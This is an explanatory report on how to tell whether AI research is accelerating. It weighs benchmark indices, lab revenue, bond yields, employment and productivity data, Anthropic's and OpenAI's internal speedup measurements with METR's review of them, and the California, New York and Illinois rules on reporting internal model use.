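Most tests of AI models don't stay useful for long. Within one to three years the best models tend to score close to full marks, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking many tests, old and new, on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

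expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Because many models have taken some of the same tests, a computer can estimate all three quantities together. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The same formula shows how an old test can hide acceleration. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should get half the marks, and a model at 155 about 95.3 percent. If the next model gains 5 points of capability, its mark rises to 98.2 percent. If it gains 10, its mark rises to 99.3 percent. The second gain is twice the first, but the marks differ by only about one percentage point, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

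Replacing a saturated test also makes it harder to compare scores over time. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, changed its index twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra came out. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Astra's score fell from 61 to 55 to 53, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 66 to 57 to 53. Neither model had changed, but anyone comparing scores from different versions of the index would have thought AI was getting worse.

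Epoch AI's index is better suited to measuring trends. Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. A later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from earlier kinds. Since September 2024, reasoning models have raised the best score by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

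Progress has stayed close to a straight line since then. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in the analysis had beaten it by mid-August. By 27 August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, or about two months behind, but still within the range where Epoch AI expected 90 percent of new record-holders to fall. To score above that range, a new model would have needed about 170.5, or 5.5 points above the line. With that threshold instead of the 4 points assumed in the earlier example, a doubling of the pace would go unnoticed for nearly eight months instead of about six.

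Scores also change because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) announced a new statistical method that better estimates the index's uncertainty.

### What a faster slope can and cannot show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola (which reaches infinity on a particular date), and checked how well they predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure,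 built from unusual machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration.

Around the same time in 2024, labs let models use more computing power to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have steepened the slope. Automated research is an unlikely cause, because even in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI was making engineers more productive.

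A steady slope doesn't rule out automated research either. Progress depends on compute, human researchers and AI researchers. If a lab's compute grows more slowly while its AI contributes more, the two changes can cancel out. The index also tracks the best released model from any company, so it could miss a recent change inside one lab. METR's judgement that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 is therefore compatible with a straight line in data that ends in the summer.

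The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs have concentrated their training. Gains in other areas may have been smaller. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing about 40 percent faster in October 2024, though METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

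Scores can also overstate how useful a model is. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index. Safeguards have the opposite effect, making scores understate what a model can do. Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive questions to a weaker model, and The Decoder reports that it did so in about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's test. The lab's own staff may have a version that answers those questions itself.

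### Prices and revenue

A takeoff could move prices in either direction. Better software makes a given level of capability cheaper to supply, but a lab that wants its chips for research might charge customers more. Ordinary business decisions have also moved prices both ways in 2026. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous top model and scored 5.7 percent higher on a general index. Five months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than the version before it.

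Tracking the cost of a fixed level of performance is useful because it removes the effect of customers buying a better product, but that cost varies a lot between companies. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable $7.63, according to TRT Haber. An outsider tracking only the cheapest model at that level would have seen the price more than halve when OpenAI's Astra entered the comparison, even if neither lab's research had sped up.

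Revenue is harder to distort than benchmark scores, which depend on the choice of test. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A year earlier, quarterly revenue was $1.38 billion. The company filed the latest figures with regulators on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended. Before Anthropic began preparing to sell shares, outsiders had to rely on leaks and what the company chose to announce, as they still do for OpenAI.

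Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 132 percent, 144 percent and then 47 percent from one quarter to the next. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Yet METR found that the company's research had sped up by October, so anyone using revenue to track research would have wrongly concluded that it was slowing.

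There are several possible reasons for the mismatch. Anthropic is short of compute, so its sales depend partly on when new chips arrive. Rivals released strong models during the quarter. Sales also come from released models, so they reflect research from months earlier. Growth had been so fast that some slowing was likely anyway. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months.

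Profits are even less useful. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that loss came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

### Market prices as forecasts

Investors who expect a takeoff can buy shares in the companies that would gain from it, which moves share prices at once, before any gains appear in the companies' accounts. But a high share price can also reflect ordinary business success. Press estimates of Anthropic's value before its planned share sale ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A buyer who expected no takeoff might still pay that for a company whose sales had grown twelvefold in a year.

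Interest rates may be a better guide to expectations about the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise years before transformative AI arrives. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. So do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In the standard formula,

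real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth of consumption

*θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and impatience includes the risk of not living to spend the money. If impatience is 1 percent, *θ* is 1 and expected growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected growth of 10 percent, the rate would be 11 percent.

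Investors are rarely so sure, and uncertainty weakens the signal more than proportionally. For a takeoff that would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent after ten years, the same values imply that a 30-year bond should yield 8.3 percent if the takeoff is certain, 4.7 percent if it has an even chance, and only 3.3 percent if the chance is one in ten. People would be poorer without a takeoff and would value the bond's payout much more, so that outcome has more influence on the price. Ordinary movements in the bond market would hide a rise from 3 to 3.3 percent.

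There are other objections to inferring forecasts from interest rates. The formula assumes one typical saver, but if shareholders collect most of the gains while workers fear for their jobs, workers may save more and push rates down. Investors who foresee a takeoff may also be unable to move the market much, because betting against long-term bonds can lose money for years before it pays. Rates can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as government deficits or inflation, and borrowing to build data centres could raise them whether or not research accelerates.

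*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas an approaching takeoff should raise them. In the paper's simple economic model, the fall means that investors expected less growth, or thought extreme outcomes less likely, after the releases. The sample contains few releases, and other news may have affected yields around some of them, but the paper found no sign that bond traders were pricing in a takeoff.

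Market prices also can't reflect information that no trader has. If a lab keeps an acceleration secret, investors see only the released models and company filings that everyone else sees. A few employees might trade on what they know, but their trades would be tiny compared with the government bond market.

### Adoption and jobs

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Both figures come from the same version of the question. The reported share had jumped in late 2025, when the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function. A chart that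 combined answers to the two versions without marking the change would show a surge in adoption that didn't happen.

The survey counts businesses, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as much as a bank that has automated a whole department. Once a business has answered yes, the survey doesn't capture any further increase in its use of AI. The reported adoption rate could stay at 22 percent while AI took over far more of the work in the businesses that already use it.

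Employment statistics measure the amount of work more directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers each month, revises its estimate in each of the next two months and later checks it against tax records. In September 2025, the preliminary check lowered the count of jobs for that March by 911,000, more than half the number of software developers in the country. An early effect on a single occupation would therefore be hard to find in the national total.

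Researchers have looked instead at the workers AI is most likely to affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare workers by age and occupation. Its August 2026 update found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. AI may explain much of the gap, but higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies also hurt young programmers, and these causes are hard to separate.

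Even a strong effect on jobs would be evidence about AI that employers can buy. A lab's workforce is too small to noticeably affect national figures, and its size may not reflect how much research is automated. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170 percent more than a year earlier. It could automate most of its research and still grow by hiring salespeople and engineers to serve its customers.

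### Productivity and output

AI has changed programming more than any other work, so programming gives an early indication of how more activity turns into more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

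An earlier report suggests that code review delays some of the extra code. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineers' work, found in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams using AI heavily merged 98 percent more batches of code, but reviewing each batch took 91 percent longer. Its customers are not a random sample, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Still, both findings fit Amdahl's law.

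National productivity figures come still later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides output by hours worked and publishes the result about five weeks after each quarter. It revises the figure about a month later and again when the output data change. Output per hour rises during some recoveries because companies raise production before they hire, so one good quarter is weak evidence about AI. New technology can lower measured productivity at first because companies spend time retraining staff and reorganising their work, and statisticians don't count most of that effort as investment.

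Labs are also small relative to the economy. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, or roughly 0.2 percent of the approximately $30 trillion American economy. That share overstates its contribution, because some of the revenue comes from abroad and much of it pays for computing that other companies supply.

Official statistics would miss a research speedup inside a lab almost completely. Research that a company does for its own use has no sale price, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis values it at what it cost. If AI made a lab's research ten times as productive on the same budget, gross domestic product would include the same amount of research as before.

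### Does broad capability need the outside world?

These delays would matter little if a takeoff had to pass through the wider economy. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it would have to. He accepts that AI is beginning to build itself, but doubts that a data centre full of AI researchers could teach itself to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

He argues that models are good at programming because the internet holds vast amounts of code, which gives them direct examples of the work. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model trained on these is like a chess program trained on commentary but not on any games. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help where no such data exist.

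Reed argues that a lab that simulated the missing experience could not tell whether its models were getting better at the real task or only at the simulation. He points out that even in programming, where checking is easiest, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on a standard test. The problem is worse in business and politics, because some of the necessary information is how customers, rivals or voters will react, which nobody knows until they do. He also doesn't think a lab could first invent an AI that learns everything on the job, because the lab would need a wide range of real problems to test it.

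*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from their spread through the economy, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers have to expand gradually and learn from each stage.

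If this is right, outsiders would have plenty of warning before AI became broadly superhuman, because labs would need hospitals, factories and offices to try out their systems and share the results. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to internal deployment. But his argument covers only the jump from AI research to other fields. A lab could still speed up its AI research in private, and an AI that was superhuman only at programming could do serious damage to computer systems.

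The opposing view is that AI systems good at AI research would soon become good at other things. Better researchers could find training methods that need less experience, build more accurate simulations or work out which few experiments are worth running. Reed names Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who expect progress in AI research to make other abilities much easier to acquire.

Thousands of companies already bring practical problems to frontier labs every day. A lab could keep selling an older model, learn from how customers use it (where contracts allow) and train a better one that it doesn't release. Outsiders would see the deployment that Reed considers necessary, but it would look like ordinary business.

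Recent models provide some evidence for both sides. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than its predecessors, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems designed for robots. This is what fast transfer would look like, although related training may have helped and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick found that the same model could turn a small keyboard into a game console without public instructions. But he also found that it still fell well behind people in important areas, and Epoch AI's tests on office tasks support that finding.

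AI capabilities will probably transfer to some fields faster than to others, because the time it takes to learn from a mistake varies widely. A faulty program can fail within seconds, a bad sales campaign within weeks and an ineffective drug perhaps only after years of trials. AI could therefore become superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research while drug approvals and national output stayed close to their old trends.

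## What the labs' own measurements of speedup show

A lab can measure its own research directly, long before drug approvals or national output show any effect. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing some of these measurements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the other three labs whose compute Epoch AI estimated, do not appear to publish comparable figures.

Most published figures measure how much work AI does. To estimate a research speedup from them, an outsider has to assume how much faster that work has become and what else limits progress.

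### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code its staff merged in May. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80 percent conservative because its method of attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

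Merged code per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that code, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in total in 2024. Either engineers themselves write more code than before, or much of Claude's code was not attributed to it.

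An eightfold rise also means that the mix of work has changed. If coding used to take half the time on every project and the mix had stayed the same, even instantaneous coding would only double the code an engineer could merge, a limit Kwa uses in his analysis. To exceed that limit, engineers must be doing projects that involve more code, or writing code that adds less value.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists the project among work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company did not save four years of research.

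Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more useful, but it covers only tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

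Choosing a goal is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, it would still prefer the researchers' choices more often than not.

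### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which measures other work as well as coding. It covers how much of the research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

The first of these is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work described in its internal records, including Slack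 messages.

By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The steep rise may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because the index counts work only once it reaches a set level. If most tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have brought many of them up to it within months. The index will stop registering progress at that level once nearly all the work has reached it. Its value also depends on which tasks Anthropic counts and how it weights them. Epoch AI's first attempt at a list of AI research tasks has more than 60 in six categories, and Epoch asked readers to point out any it had missed.

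Another problem is that Claude models do the rating, and a newer model might give itself more credit for the same work or understand the records better than an older model did. Anthropic could check for this by having one fixed model rate the whole period and having people rate a sample. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company believes other labs could produce the same index, with third parties validating it.

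The company also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That is nearly six for each employee it had at the end of September, but the count does not measure the value of the agents' work.

### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. How much this adds to OpenAI's research labour depends on how much an agent gets done in a day. If it gets as much done as a researcher, OpenAI has 4.1 times the research labour its staff alone could supply. If it gets a tenth as much done, the figure is only 1.3 times.

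OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If an agent takes over a task that used to take a researcher six hours, but the researcher still spends an hour correcting the agent's work, the researcher can complete at most six times as many such tasks, however fast the agent becomes.

Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each. This could mean faster progress, but only if the extra experiments are about as informative as the old ones. On a fixed number of chips, a lab that runs twice as many experiments has half as much computing power for each, on average. Some of the extra experiments may be small tests that researchers would once have skipped as not worth the effort.

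### From a share of work to a speedup

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If *p* is 0.8 and *k* is 10, the speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Claude writes over 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, but coding is only part of research, so this figure is not an estimate of Anthropic's research speedup. If *p* is 0.26, the share of research that Claude leads, the speedup can't exceed 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, even if that work takes no time.

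| Share of work that AI speeds up | How much faster it becomes | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 times | 1.3 |
| 26% | Unlimited | 1.35 |
| 80% | 2 times | 1.7 |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 |
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 |
| 90% | 2 times | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 |

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled can be well above 1.35 because Claude also helps with most of the work it does not lead. Suppose 26 percent of the work is at AL4, 64 percent is at AL3 and the remaining 10 percent is unchanged. If AI makes the AL4 work 5 times faster and the AL3 work 1.2 times faster, the work as a whole speeds up about 1.5 times. If it makes them 20 and 3 times faster, the work as a whole speeds up about 3.1 times, but Anthropic's index stays the same.

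The formula also requires *p* to be the share of work before AI, but Anthropic bases its index on current records. Suppose a lab now spends 26 percent of its time on tasks that AI has made ten times faster. Before AI, a year of its present work would have taken 2.6 + 0.74 = 3.34 years, so the lab has sped up 3.3 times, instead of the 1.3 times the formula gives when *p* is 26 percent. But if nobody would have bothered with most of those tasks before AI, as with some of the 800 fixes, the lab's research may hardly have sped up at all.

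### Asking the staff

A lab can also ask its researchers how much faster AI has made them, and the answers have risen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic system card, heavy users reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean of more than three, presumably because a few very large answers raised the mean, according to a post quoted on LessWrong by wunan. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. By autumn, users of the strongest internal model reported a 12-fold gain, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

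People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, even after doing it. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased it by 19 percent, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Their work with AI took about one and a half times as long as they thought (1.19 / 0.80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the error may be different now. Anthropic cited METR's research as a reason to think the real gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

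METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

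METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If a lab's survey asks only whether a model could replace a researcher, everyone might answer no even if AI has already tripled the pace of research.

The public could not check the rest of the case either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey whose results the report only summarised.

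### Measuring the models themselves

A lab avoids many of these problems if it measures how fast its best models improve, including unreleased ones. Anthropic uses this kind of measure in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Acceleration is dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

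Anthropic described the speedup more cautiously in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

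Both versions of the August report were compatible with an estimate just under two, but only the private version showed how close the estimate was to that threshold, which was the most useful information.

Anthropic's system cards gave rising figures for the speedup that autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites at least 1.5 times from the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate in November was 1.9 times.

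Using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

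Outsiders using public evidence could easily reach another conclusion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models. METR had data on three of them, which finished training between July and October. But a few points at the end of a line have a large effect on its slope, so later models could change the estimate considerably.

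METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but warned that this was substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would then have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. METR's central figures fall slightly short of a doubling, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

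### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra's rough estimate is nine times. It assumes that algorithms and training compute each normally supply half of the progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). The estimate also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that compute for experiments stays on its old path. Labour then has to become nine times as productive to triple the pace of algorithmic progress, because √9 = 3.

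To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithms, which implies four to nine times for labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research moves faster, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Accounting for this, she arrives at about ten times for labour, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

The agreement depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1, a 12-fold gain in labour would make algorithms improve only about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, even before easy improvements ran out. METR's estimate would then be hard to explain unless experiments had also become much more efficient. The staff's answers and the benchmark trend therefore support each other less than the similar numbers suggest.

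### Four models of automation

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automated research might develop. The first is a productivity explosion, in which AI takes over a growing share of the work and soon overcomes each bottleneck. Productivity might rise by 20 percent at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. The second is a "fizzle", and the third is a limit set by Amdahl's law. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central even if research becomes very fast.

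| Model | What happens to the pace of research | How it would explain Claude leading 26 percent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | It keeps rising | An early point on a steepening curve |
| Fizzle | It may rise, then levels off | AI is doing more research, with shrinking returns |
| Amdahl's law | It rises to a limit | AI took over the easier tasks first |
| Expanding pie | It may rise a lot, but still depends on people | Staff have moved to tasks that did not exist before |

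All four are compatible with what Anthropic has disclosed. In June the company reported that human code review had become a bottleneck, as one would expect under the Amdahl's law model. But Claude now reviews code too, and Anthropic estimated that having it review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Someone who expects an explosion could see this bottleneck disappearing within a year or two. Someone who expects an expanding pie could answer that people will then have to design better tests of Claude's reviews. By November, METR had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but a bottleneck may not show until the other work is fast enough to be held up by it.

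Tests of harder work would help tell the models apart. Toner and colleagues ranked research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and then proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that evidence about those levels might not appear until shortly before full automation. Anthropic's test of next steps is an early attempt to measure the third level. In April 2026 the company also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and let them design every experiment. The agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two researchers working for about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

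Toner and colleagues describe companies' data on their own use of AI as a trailing indicator, because a model must be able to do a task before staff start using it for that task. The amount of human intervention, or how a lab divides compute between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people, might show a change in the type of work sooner than the overall share of work done with AI. Hiring would probably change more slowly, since a company could stop relying on some employees well before it dismissed them.

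### How much clearer the view is from inside

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. This let them see models that outsiders did not have and rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. An outsider could not rule that out using only Anthropic's released models and published figures.

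The access also changed researchers' expectations. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The evidence inside Anthropic was good enough to show that progress had accelerated and that AI was probably the main cause, but not to distinguish a modest speedup from a tripling. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 means that Anthropic made between about 16 and 36 months of progress at the old pace in a year. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's co-founder McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding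 up research.

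## Reporting duties and outside evaluators for unreleased models

METR could measure the pace of Anthropic's research only because the company gave it access. Some laws require labs to report on models they use internally. But these laws deal with how dangerous a model is, and a lab can comply with all of them without telling anyone how fast its research is moving.

### What the rules require

| Rule | When a lab reports on internal use | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
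|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Every three months | Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Every three months | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Every three months | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Enacted in summer 2026; audits start in 2028 |
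| EU Code of Practice | By the time the model goes on sale, then in updates | European AI Office | In use; EU power to fine since August 2026 |

California's *SB 53* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, about a twentieth of what a data centre like Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Summaries are due every three months or on another schedule agreed with the state, so a sudden jump in capability need not bring the next one forward.

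The public does not see these summaries, because developers submit them confidentially and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover internal use, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact trade secrets. They must also publish a report on each new model before making it available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. A model used only inside the lab does not need a report.

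Officials can learn of accidents with internal models sooner, because SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly report on these incidents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the report will combine and anonymize the information, so readers may not learn which lab had an accident.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its duty to send summaries about internal use matches California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Anyone reporting an incident must also state whether it involved internal use (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), so New York's regulator could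 count the incidents that happen before release.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before "extensive internal use" as well as before release, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first audits are due from 1 January 2028.

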